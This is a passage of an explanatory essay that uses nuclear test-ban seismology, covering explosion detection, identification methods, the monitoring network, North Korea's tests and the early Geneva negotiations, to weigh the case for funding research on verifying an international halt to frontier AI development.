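# Nuclear test-ban seismology as a precedent for research on verifying an AI halt

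## The argument from the test ban to an AI halt

Test-ban seismology is the branch of earthquake science that studies how to detect underground nuclear explosions from far away and tell them apart from earthquakes. The United States government began funding this research on a large scale in 1959, while it was negotiating a nuclear test ban with the Soviet Union and doubted that it would detect a secret Soviet test. Some people who want the world to have the option of stopping frontier AI (the most capable AI systems of the day) cite that research as a precedent. They want governments and donors to fund work on verifying an AI agreement now, before any government has agreed to stop.

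### Nuclear tests and the treaties that limit them

A nuclear test is the deliberate detonation of a nuclear weapon to find out how it behaves or to make a political point, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is Nuclear Testing?* (2023). The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* contrasts a test ban, which affects how good a country's weapons are, with other arms treaties, which cap how many it has. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, thinks that without testing, a new nuclear state would find it difficult or impossible to develop the high-yield warheads that ballistic missiles need.

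The campaign against nuclear testing drew its public support from concern about fallout. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, fallout had turned up by 1959 in milk and wheat from the northern part of the country. President Kennedy also believed that a ban would keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 both he and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to lower the tension between them. None of these motives came from seismology, which matters when judging what the research achieved.

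Three test-ban treaties matter most for the comparison with AI. Their terms, as Nikitin (2016), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, sets them out for the US Congress, are these:

- The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.
- The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibits American and Soviet underground weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons of TNT, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 extended the same limit to explosions for peaceful purposes.
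- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions.

Signing a treaty does not bring it into force. The United States ratified the 1974 treaty only in 1990. The 1996 treaty takes effect when 44 listed states have all signed and ratified it, and thirty years later some still have not. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China has not ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Countries nonetheless behave much as if the ban applied. Only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017.

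### AI computing and what a halt would stop

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In training, a developer adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model performs well. In inference, somebody runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, explains in its *Summary* (2026) of verification methods that both use specialised chips, usually clustered in large data centres for efficiency. An agreement could allow inference and forbid training. Tristan Harris, the host of the Center for Humane Technology interview *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, imagines a rule under which everyone may run GPT-5 but nobody may train GPT-6.

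The usual unit for this work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: roughly, one addition or multiplication. The total for a training run is

C = n × r × t

where n is the number of chips, r is the number of operations that each chip actually performs per second, and t is the time in seconds. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 100 days do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Half as many chips running for twice as long would do the same. So an inspector who knows only how many chips a country has does not yet know what it has trained.

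Most of the proposals would start from the chips anyway. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI's Technical Governance Team give four reasons: advanced training needs many chips, large numbers of them are detectable, they are easy to count, and few companies make them. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress says in the Center for Humane Technology interview that Nvidia designs about 90% of the world's AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of those. Janet Egan, another guest in the interview, points out that data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to control because people can copy them. Barnett and Scher say the advantage of controlling chips may not last, because better algorithms may reduce the number of chips that dangerous AI requires and more countries may learn to make their own.

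Barnett and Scher also define a "Halt" as a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, lasting until the field has good grounds for thinking that it can continue without catastrophe. They define an "Off Switch" as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let governments impose a Halt. Governments could build the Off Switch without committing to a Halt. If they did impose one, Barnett and Scher expect up to three stages: a response to any immediate emergency, then a pause of months to years, then a moratorium of years or longer.

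Barnett and Scher compare this "Off Switch and Halt" scenario with three others. In one, the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. In another, governments continue to leave AI companies mostly alone. In the third, rival states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. They judge that all three carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

Their Halt is broader than the closest AI counterpart of a test ban, which would be an international stop to developing more capable models while existing ones kept running. States that gave up nuclear testing likewise kept the weapons they already had.

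### The five premises

The argument from the test ban turns on verification, which means judging from monitoring data and other evidence whether a party keeps an agreement. Written out step by step, it goes like this:

1. Doubt about verification was a real obstacle to test bans.
2. Publicly funded research removed much of that doubt.
3. This made agreements possible that would otherwise have failed.
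4. Similar doubt holds back an AI halt.
5. Research can reduce that doubt far enough and soon enough.

The conclusion is that somebody should fund the research before the political will for a halt exists.

The claim that doubt obstructed test bans is the easiest to support. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* says the early talks "hung up on the subject of verification", as Washington pressed for inspections and Moscow resisted them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that by early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. That summer the negotiators dropped underground tests from the treaty, which removed the need for inspectors, and according to the JFK Library they then finished in 12 days.

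*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the basic reason to expect the same trouble with AI. A state that limits its own AI while a rival secretly continues could end up at a strategic disadvantage, so states may refuse to limit themselves unless they can trust others to do the same. It is less clear that this distrust is what prevents a halt today. Barnett and Scher, who want a halt, say that the hardest part of building an Off Switch is persuading the key decision makers. The two obstacles may be connected, since a leader might dismiss a halt because it looks impossible to verify. If they are separate, even perfect verification would leave the decision makers unpersuaded.

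How much research would be enough depends on who is trying to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes an opponent with the resources of a state, which might spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and potentially billions more on defeating the verifier's methods. Verification tools would therefore have to do more than catch a careless company.

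The word "before" also implies an unstated premise, that scientists could not do the research quickly once leaders asked for it. If they could, nobody would need to fund it in advance. The nuclear record gives some support for this premise. The National Academies' *Introduction* to a 1997 study of test-ban monitoring says that a monitoring capability should ideally exist before a political agreement, but that politics generally sets the timing of treaties. It attributes part of the 16-year delay in ratifying the 1974 treaty to the two sides waiting until the late 1980s to take steps to calibrate their monitoring. For AI the question is open, and Barnett and Scher's list of research questions includes which parts of an Off Switch need years of preparation and which ones governments could put together at short notice.

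### Who argues this way

The five premises are a composite. Different people supply different parts of the argument, and they do not all want the same thing.

Barnett and Scher think that AI alignment, the research problem of shaping the goals of AI systems, may take decades to solve, while AI capable of catastrophe could arrive in the 2020s. If both estimates are right, alignment will not be ready in time unless something halts AI development. In May 2025 they saw too little consensus for a halt, so they asked for the option of one. They say that no past case is a perfect analogy, partly because the technologies that states have restricted before often had only modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will be extremely useful well before the point where its development has to stop. They offer the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances as precedents.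 The convention still has no standing international verification regime, as Daley notes, so it shows that states can agree to a ban but is little evidence of whether verification research helps them do so.

The nuclear evidence comes mainly from *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), which reviews three groups of agreements: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and the test bans. Baker concludes that, given certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of checking rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than ones that nuclear arms control managed. This is encouraging for the idea that research can reduce the doubt, but Baker was not writing about a general halt. One of the report's example rules would stop the training of a large model only if its ability to carry out cyberattacks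 reached a set level. Baker also warns that an AI treaty could fail for many reasons other than verification.

The explicit link to the test-ban programmes comes from Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* appeared after 28 July 2026, when leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI. Amodo names two models for the work: Project Vela, the American research programme on detecting nuclear explosions, and the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. It calls its aim "radical optionality". Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in the conclusion. It also asserts the historical lesson without arguing for it.

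Others make the same case for early work but rely less on history. Egan advises having the technology ready for whatever governments eventually agree to regulate. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya thinks that research done in advance could be decisive if leaders came to see AI as an extreme risk and had little time to act. Cankaya also complains that the field is short of talent and money.

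### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that verification "made agreements possible" has two readings, and much of the argument depends on which is meant. On the strong reading, leaders agreed to the bans because the science had advanced, and would not have agreed otherwise. On the weak reading, leaders wanted a ban for other reasons, and verification let them have one without taking the other side's word.

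Fist comes close to the strong claim when he describes a global network of 300 monitoring stations as the technology that allowed the 1996 treaty to happen. But Baker explains that the treaty itself called for building that network, and the National Academies still described it as not fully deployed in 1997. The decades of research behind the network are a better candidate for what made the treaty possible. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says, more cautiously, that advances in verification "helped negotiators create" the treaties of 1974 and 1996.

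Other episodes also fit the weak claim better. In 1963 the parties could not agree on a verification regime, but they signed a ban limited to the atmosphere, space and the oceans because each thought its existing systems could monitor tests there. President Carter later came close to agreement on a comprehensive ban, then pulled back. According to Nikitin, he gave way to people who wanted more tests to keep old weapons reliable and to develop new ones, and better seismometers would not have addressed their concerns. Daley argues that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none. But Daley also thinks technical work can come first, and cites the international group of scientists who spent two decades testing methods later included in the 1996 treaty.

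The weak claim is enough to support funding the research, but it makes the case depend on a forecast. Let p be the probability that leaders come to want a halt while one would still help. Let a be the chance that they then achieve it if the research is already done, and b the chance if it is not. The research raises the probability of a halt by

p × (a − b)

With purely illustrative values of 10% for p, 50% for a and 20% for b, the gain is three percentage points. Someone who thinks a halt would prevent human extinction will think that gain justifies almost any spending on the research. Someone who puts p near zero, or who thinks a halt would be a mistake, will disagree. If the strong claim is right, the research would also raise p, and the case for it would depend much less on today's politics.

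The formula leaves out other uses of the tools. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) counts as verification, for example, checking whether a developer has applied specified safety tests and what those tests found. Fist thinks much of the same technology could serve both a coordinated slowdown and an agreement to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. To the extent that this is right, some of the research would be useful even if no government ever wanted a halt.

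## Detecting an explosion and telling it from an earthquake

Whether research could remove the doubt about test bans depended on how much seismologists could learn from ground shaking recorded far from its source. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) divides this work into four steps: detection (concluding that an event happened), location, identification (telling an explosion from an earthquake or anything else) and characterisation, which includes estimating the yield. A network can be good at detection and still poor at identification, and much of the argument over test bans was about events that were detected but could not be confidently identified.

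### How an explosion shakes the ground

An underground nuclear explosion pushes outward on the surrounding rock with roughly equal force in every direction. The push travels away as a P wave, in which the rock moves back and forth along the line of travel, as air does in a sound wave. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock that have built up stress over a long time suddenly slide past each other along a fault. This sideways movement mainly produces S waves, in which the rock moves at right angles to the direction of travel. S waves travel at about 60% of the speed of P waves, so they arrive later. Seismologists call both kinds body waves because they pass through the body of the Earth. Earthquakes also readily produce surface waves, which travel along the Earth's surface.

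Real explosions are more complicated than the simplest model, in which an explosion makes only P waves. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Identifying Seismic Events* (1988) reports that early researchers expected explosions to produce hardly any horizontal shearing waves, but found in the early 1960s that some produced strong ones. After that, seismologists put little trust in a method of identification until it had passed tests on records of actual explosions and earthquakes.

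P waves weaken very little between about 2,500 and 9,000 km from their source, so the United States could monitor the interior of the Soviet Union from stations outside its borders. Waves recorded within about 1,600 km, called regional waves, travel through the crust and the top of the mantle. They carry more information, but these layers are the most complicated part of the Earth and distort the waves.

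### Finding the source

A good station may record tens or hundreds of signals a day. Analysts first work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. Then they look for a source that fits the arrival times. The source has four unknowns (latitude, longitude, depth and time of origin), so they need at least four arrivals. They start from a guess, calculate when waves from it should have reached each station, compare these times with the records, and adjust the guess until the mismatch is as small as possible.

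Even one station can give a rough distance. Suppose that P waves travel at 6 km per second and S waves at 3.6. Over a distance of d kilometres, the S wave falls behind by

d/3.6 − d/6 = d/9 seconds

so a gap of 40 seconds puts the source 360 km away. An array, which is a group of seismometers spread over an area, can also measure the direction from which a wave came. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, describe a Norwegian array, finished in 1970, with 22 clusters of instruments across 110 km.

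The result is an area on the map that probably contains the event. Part of the error comes from timing weak signals, and part from imperfect knowledge of the rock. Analysts will put the event in the wrong place if waves travel faster along some path than they assume, so they correct for this with reference events whose location they already know. The size of the area also matters legally, because the 1996 treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 18 km.

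### From magnitude to yield

The magnitude that matters most here is the body-wave magnitude, written m<sub>b</sub>. Seismologists calculate it from the size of the P wave at each station, correct for distance and depth, and average the results. The scale is logarithmic: one unit more means a wave ten times larger. Past explosions of known yield Y, in kilotons, fit a line of the form

m<sub>b</sub> = a + b log Y

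For explosions in hard rock at the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, cite a = 4.45 and b = 0.75. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so 1 kiloton gives a magnitude of 4.45. For 150 kilotons, the limit in the 1974 treaty,

m<sub>b</sub> = 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18 ≈ 6.1

An explosion 150 times as powerful therefore makes P waves only about 43 times as large. One reason is that testers bury bigger explosions deeper to contain them. According to the National Research Council, b would be 1 at a constant depth.

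To estimate an unknown yield, one runs the formula backwards:

Y = 10<sup>(m<sub>b</sub> − a)/b</sup>

Small errors in a, the site-dependent constant in the formula relating magnitude to yield, cause large errors in the estimated yield, Y. The rock under the Nevada Test Site transmits P waves less well than the rock at Semipalatinsk, and a is about 4.05 there. An explosion in Nevada would need a yield of about 510 kilotons to produce the same magnitude as a 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk. This difference fed a long dispute over Soviet yields.

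Yield estimates for small explosions are also harder to calibrate because there are few known examples. Near 1 kiloton, the National Academies put the uncertainty in yield at about a factor of two. Below that, the National Research Council sets b, the slope of the magnitude-yield line, to 1, reasoning that nobody would bury a tiny test as shallowly as the usual line implies. At magnitude 3.4, this gives a yield of 90 tons, while b = 0.75 would give 40. Seismologists are still working on the relation. *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (Peacock, 2026) fits a new line to confined explosions in solid rock, leaving out those fired in cavities or near the surface.

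### Why detection is easier than identification

To detect and locate an event, a network mostly needs the first P wave to stand out from the background noise at three or more stations. To identify the event, analysts usually also have to measure other signals, such as the S waves, the surface waves or a faint reflection, and noise may hide these even when the first P wave is clear.

The National Academies put the gap between detecting an event and identifying it at about half a magnitude unit for distant stations, so the waves have to be about three times as large for identification. Regional stations can narrow the gap and, in the best case, close it. An AI verifier would face a comparable gap between noticing a data centre and working out whether it is training a new model or running an old one.

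*Identifying Seismic Events* illustrates the gap between detection and identification. A network of about a dozen arrays, all outside the Soviet Union, would have had a 90% chance of detecting a Soviet event of magnitude 3.5 and a 90% chance of identifying one of magnitude 4.0. About 180 earthquakes of magnitude 4.0 or more struck Soviet land areas each year. If the network failed to identify one in ten, the United States would have been left with about 18 unexplained events a year. But any given test of that size would still have had only a one-in-ten chance of escaping identification, so the Soviet Union could not have counted on hiding 18 tests among the earthquakes. If the chances were independent, three tests would have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of all escaping identification.

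### Ways of identifying an event

Identification works largely by elimination. Analysts clear as many events as they can on simple grounds and save the harder methods for the rest.

Location rules out an explosion for more events than any other method. An explosion in the ocean would send out sound waves that underwater microphones pick up easily, so an event under the sea without such a signal is an earthquake. About two-thirds of Soviet earthquakes happened offshore. On land, analysts can sometimes rule out an explosion because there is no sign of human activity at the site. Location doesn't help when a small earthquake happens close to a test site. In 1992, a magnitude 2.7 earthquake struck near the Russian test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, and the area in which it probably lay included the site itself.

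Depth is the next most useful clue, because people cannot drill very far down. The deepest nuclear explosions up to 1988 were at about 2.5 km, while many earthquakes start below 10 km. To be safe, *Identifying Seismic Events* requires high confidence that an event was deeper than 15 km before calling it an earthquake from depth alone. Analysts measure depth partly from an echo. Some of the energy goes up from the source, bounces off the surface and follows the first P wave to the station. If waves near the source travel at 6 km per second and go nearly straight up, the echo arrives about 5 seconds after the first P wave for a source 15 km down, and about a third of a second after it for a source 1 km down. This works in principle at any magnitude, but the echo from a small event may be too faint to find, and many earthquakes are shallow, including most of those near the Nevada Test Site.

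The classic method compares an event's body-wave magnitude, m<sub>b</sub>, with its surface-wave magnitude, M<sub>s</sub>. m<sub>b</sub> measures waves with a period of about one second, and M<sub>s</sub> measures waves with a period of about 20 seconds. An earthquake breaks a large area of rock, which produces long-period waves. An explosion is smaller and more sudden, so it puts more of its energy into short-period waves. A shallow earthquake therefore normally has a larger M<sub>s</sub> than an explosion with the same m<sub>b</sub>.

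For 72 nuclear tests in hard rock, *A Physical Basis for Ms-Yield Scaling in Hard Rock* finds

M<sub>s</sub> = 2.50 + 0.80 log Y

A 150-kiloton test then has an M<sub>s</sub> of about 4.2 and an m<sub>b</sub> of 6.1. The method is harder to use for a 1-kiloton test, where the figures are 2.5 and 4.45, because surface waves that weak are very hard to detect at a distance. *Identifying Seismic Events* puts the start of this difficulty at about m<sub>b</sub> 4.5 for stations outside the country concerned. Strong surface waves can identify an event as an earthquake, but if none are detected, the event might be an explosion or the signal might just be too weak. Some Nevada explosions also fell between the earthquake and explosion groups.

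An explosion pushes the ground outward on all sides, so the first movement at every station should be upward. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so one clear downward first movement shows that an event was an earthquake. In the late 1950s scientists hoped this test would settle most cases, but it disappointed them because distant stations sample only a narrow range of the directions in which waves leave the source. Earthquakes near Lop Nor, the Chinese test site, typically start with an upward movement at all the distant stations, just as an explosion would. According to the National Research Council, a closer station at Urumqi, about 250 km away, recorded clear downward starts for 7 of 20 events near Lop Nor. Upward starts at every station therefore cannot prove an explosion, since the ground might have first moved downward somewhere without a seismometer.

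At regional distances, analysts can tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing P waves with S waves. An explosion pushes outward on the surrounding rock, while an earthquake is a slip along a fault, so explosions put more of their energy into P waves and earthquakes put more into S waves. Analysts can make this comparison at high frequencies, such as 6 to 8 cycles per second, where even small events leave usable signals.

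In 1988 it was unclear how well this method would work. Some early attempts to separate small Nevada tests from small earthquakes in the western United States had discouraging results, and experts disagreed about whether the cause was the local rock, the instruments or the method itself. By 2012 the National Research Council could cite Novaya Zemlya, Lop Nor and North Korea as places where the P-to-S ratio separated past tests from earthquakes. It also reported that explosions as small as a few tons had been identified. Near Lop Nor, six nuclear tests had higher P-to-S ratios than most of the 27 earthquakes in the comparison.

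The method needs nearby stations and a record of local earthquakes to calibrate against. It works less well where the rock strongly absorbs S waves, as in parts of the Middle East, because the S waves that would mark an event as an earthquake may fade before they reach a station. Only larger events can be identified there.

Each method fails in different circumstances, so analysts use several at once. A magnitude 4.3 event near Lop Nor in March 2003 was hard to identify from distant stations, but special studies found five kinds of evidence that it was an earthquake: the P-to-S ratio, a downward first movement at Urumqi, echoes from the surface, a model of the full wave pattern, and some comparisons of M<sub>s</sub> with m<sub>b</sub>. A smaller event in August 1997 caused more public trouble. Press reports described it as explosion-like, and the first estimates of its location were poor.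 Data from Norway, Finland and Spitsbergen soon placed it under the Kara Sea, well away from the Russian test site, and its P-to-S ratio matched those of earthquakes. The National Research Council counts fewer than about one such problem event a year.

### Why small events are harder

The number of events that are not nuclear tests rises steeply as the magnitude falls. The earthquake counts below come from *Identifying Seismic Events*. The yields come from the hard-rock formula, with b = 0.75 above 1 kiloton and b = 1 below it.

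| Magnitude (m<sub>b</sub>) | Yield of an undisguised explosion | Earthquakes per year at or above this magnitude, worldwide | The same, on Soviet land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 5,400 tons | 950 | 23 |
| 4.5 | 1,200 tons | 2,700 | 67 |
| 4.0 | 350 tons | 7,500 | 183 |
| 3.5 | 110 tons | 21,000 | 500 |
| 3.0 | 35 tons | 59,000 | 1,400 |
| 2.5 | 11 tons | 170,000 | 4,000 |

A verifier who wants to monitor explosions down to 35 tons instead of 1,200 must therefore deal with about twenty times as many earthquakes. Fewer stations record each small event, because its waves fade into the noise before they have gone far. Most of the stations that do record it are at regional distances, where the crust complicates the signal.

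Seismometers record mine blasts as well as earthquakes, and in the early 1990s it seemed that these blasts might overwhelm the monitoring of a complete test ban. Industrial countries were using about 5 million tons of chemical explosive a year and setting off a few hundred blasts of more than 1 kiloton each. Khalturin and colleagues calculate that if every blast had shaken the ground as efficiently as a buried nuclear test, there would have been hundreds of events a year above magnitude 4.5 and several an hour between 3.0 and 3.5.

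The real numbers were about a hundred times lower. Mining companies normally divide a large blast into many small charges and fire them one after another, which makes the signal weaker by 1.5 to 2 magnitude units. It also spreads the source over an area and over time, so the signal looks more like a small earthquake than a nuclear test. However, Khalturin and colleagues found a few places where blasts of several hundred tons were only about half a unit weaker than a buried test, and thought these might need special attention.

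A single buried chemical charge, however, pushes on the rock the same way a nuclear device does, so in theory the signals should be alike. *Identifying Seismic Events* suggests dealing with such cases by agreement, for example by requiring countries to announce certain blasts in advance or to accept inspections. Radioactive gas or dust, if any escapes, can also show that the explosion was nuclear.

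### What the monitoring network achieves

The treaty's International Monitoring System is designed to have 170 seismic stations, plus others that detect sound in the air and the sea or sample the air for radioactive material. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs it from Vienna, but under the treaty, member states decide what an event was. According to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025), 307 of the 321 planned monitoring facilities were collecting data by late 2025.

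In 1997 the National Academies expected a 1-kiloton explosion to register between magnitude 3.8 and 4.5, depending on the site. Near Lop Nor the average would be 4.3, but magnitudes vary, so identifying nine in ten such tests would mean identifying everything above 4.1. Detection has to reach half a unit lower than identification, to 3.6. Ten years later the network was doing better than this in Asia, Europe and North Africa, where it had a 90% chance of detecting an event of magnitude 3.4 with 38 of its 50 main seismic stations sending data, the National Research Council reports. For events anywhere in the world, it had the same chance at magnitude 3.8. These two magnitudes correspond to explosions of 90 and 220 tons in rock that transmits waves well, and 220 and 560 tons in poorer rock.

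The threshold is lower in places that are monitored more closely. At Novaya Zemlya, which has few earthquakes and several sensitive arrays within range, it is between magnitude 2.0 and 2.5, or 5 to 15 tons. All these figures are for explosions that nobody has tried to hide. Firing a device in a large cavity, known as decoupling, would raise the thresholds considerably.

The CTBTO (2026) makes the more cautious claim that its own system can detect tests down to about 500 tons, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

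### North Korea's tests

North Korea's six announced tests between October 2006 and September 2017 are the best real trial of the network, which detected all six.

North Korea's first nuclear test was the hardest to detect. It registered magnitude 4.1, and the network was only about 60% complete, according to the Arms Control Association. Twenty-two seismic stations still detected it, and analysts located it to within 880 square kilometres, just inside the limit for an on-site inspection. The CTBTO reports that 61 stations detected the second test, in 2009, and 96 detected the third, in 2013. The area of uncertainty also shrank, to 265 square kilometres in 2009, and the Seismological Society of America gives about 100 for the best of the later locations. Some of the improvement came from new stations and some from larger explosions.

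The 2006 test was also a trial of the identification methods, since nobody had exploded a nuclear device in that region before. The P-to-S ratio clearly identified it as an explosion. The older comparison of M<sub>s</sub> with m<sub>b</sub> separated the 2006 and 2009 tests from nearby earthquakes less well than it had separated earlier tests elsewhere. The National Research Council suggests depth of burial may be the reason. With the older method alone, seismologists would have been less certain that the first North Korean test was an explosion.

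Seismic waves did not show that the explosions were nuclear. According to the CTBTO, proof that the 2006 test was nuclear came two weeks later, when a station 7,500 km away in Yellowknife, Canada, detected traces of radioactive xenon. Nobody detected radioactive material from the 2009 test, and the US Director of National Intelligence said only that it was "probably" nuclear. Stations in Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon after the 2013 test. The CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* describes the last and largest event as consistent with a man-made explosion and does not call it nuclear on the seismic evidence alone.

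The yields are less certain than the detections. *North Korea Nuclear Tests* lists estimates by Yao and colleagues (2018) that range from 0.48 kilotons in 2006 to 109 kilotons, give or take 49, in 2017. The hard-rock formula roughly matches both of these estimates, giving about 0.45 kilotons for the 2006 magnitude of 4.1 and about 160, near the top of the range, for the 2017 magnitude of 6.1. It fits poorly for tests in between. The 2009 test registered 4.5, which gives 1.2 kilotons, but Yao and colleagues estimate 7.7 and US intelligence said "a few". North Korea had not disclosed how deep it buried the device or in what conditions, and without that information a magnitude gives only a rough yield.

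The North Korean record is limited as evidence about verification in general. North Korea wanted the world to know about its tests and announced them. It also conducted them in one small area of a seismically quiet region, where an earthquake above magnitude 4 happens only once every few years, compared with about once a week in Iran.

A recent dispute concerns events below the threshold. In February 2026 US officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test near Lop Nor on 22 June 2020. One of them put the magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. By the formula, that would be an undisguised explosion of about 20 tons or a larger, muffled one. The CTBTO confirmed that its stations had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but said they were far below the level at which it could identify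 the cause. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, has since searched that day's records for weak signals by comparing waveforms, a technique that can find events too small for routine processing. The treaty provides for on-site inspections in such cases, but no state can request one until the treaty enters into force.

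## The funded research and the joint tests, 1958 to 1996

When governments first asked whether they could police a test ban, seismologists had not yet worked out most of the methods for identifying an explosion. In early 1958 they had records of only one fully contained underground nuclear test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier, conducted in Nevada in September 1957. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts how uncertain it was even how far away Rainier had been detected. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which developed and tested American nuclear weapons, announced that no seismometer more than 400 km away had detected it. After scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a record from Alaska, but that record showed many other signals of about the same size on the same day.

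### The Geneva network

The Soviet government also wanted to ban tests before setting up monitoring, while the US government wanted the monitoring first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides work out how to monitor a ban. Khrushchev objected that a test ban was a political matter, but accepted the proposal in May.

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada held 30 sessions with colleagues from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. They soon agreed that underground tests were the hardest to detect and would determine the size of the monitoring network.

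The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought existing earthquake stations could monitor underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that the world would need about 650 stations to identify 90% of events as large as a 1-kiloton explosion. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, plus ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more, but only a small percentage of those equivalent to 1 kiloton.

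Both sides agreed to recommend a network based on Penney's. Inspectors would have to investigate the events it could not identify, which the Soviet experts put at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* gives the search area for each inspection as 40 to 80 square miles, or roughly 100 to 200 square kilometres. The experts did not settle who would send the inspectors. The Western delegates wanted an inspection after every suspicious unidentified event, while the Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

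### Hardtack II and the quarrel over the data

Eisenhower offered formal negotiations the day after the conference ended, and they began on 31 October. All three nuclear powers tested heavily in the weeks before. The American series, Hardtack II, included several underground explosions, whose seismic signals undermined the agreement reached in Geneva.

In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the proposed network would reach its 90% mark at about 20 kilotons, not 5. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

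These estimates were far too pessimistic. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s, seismologists knew the true figure for the Soviet Union and China was about zero. Romney had made several errors, all of which raised the estimates. He assumed 20,000 earthquakes a year above magnitude 4 worldwide, but the modern count is about 7,500. He thought the Geneva network would detect events reliably only down to magnitude 4 or 4.5, when 3 to 3.5 would have been more accurate. He also underestimated the magnitude that an explosion of a given yield produces. Only two of the Hardtack II explosions, of 5 and 19 kilotons, had produced records good enough for judging the network.

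Soviet and American scientists met again in Geneva in late 1959 to go over the new data. They came away with different formulas for the magnitude M of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a 1-kiloton explosion, the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so this difference greatly changes the number of earthquakes larger than the explosion. The American scientists concluded that there were 25,000 a year, and the Soviet scientists concluded that there were 3,000.

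Barth traces much of the disagreement to choices about which readings to keep. The Soviet scientists threw out readings from stations 1,100 to 2,500 km from the explosion, where the structure of the Earth weakens the waves. The Americans kept them, which lowered the average. The two sides also argued about whether the American seismometers met the 1958 specifications and which magnitude scale to use. Every scientist ended up on the side of his own government, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was a good idea. Barth found nothing in the official records to show that the Soviet scientists were arguing in bad faith, or that the American government had told its scientists to stress disagreement.

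Later measurements in Nevada put a typical 1-kiloton explosion at magnitude 3.92, about halfway between the two claims. The comparison is rough because seismologists have since changed how they measure magnitude. In 1959 neither side could show this to the other. The Americans had fired the explosions and chosen the instruments, so the Soviet delegation could always question the data.

### The Berkner panel and Project Vela

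Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, asked a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner how to restore the capability that the Geneva network seemed to have lost. In its March 1959 report, the panel proposed 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, and extra unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions. The panel expected the network with these additions to identify 98% of events equivalent to 1 kiloton.

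The panel also called for basic research. It wanted modern instruments at 100 to 200 existing stations around the world, seismometers in deep boreholes, computer analysis of the records and a programme of experimental explosions. It proposed to spend about $18 million a year on seismology, plus $12 million in each of two years on the explosions. Until then, US national funding for basic seismology had been about $0.7 million a year.

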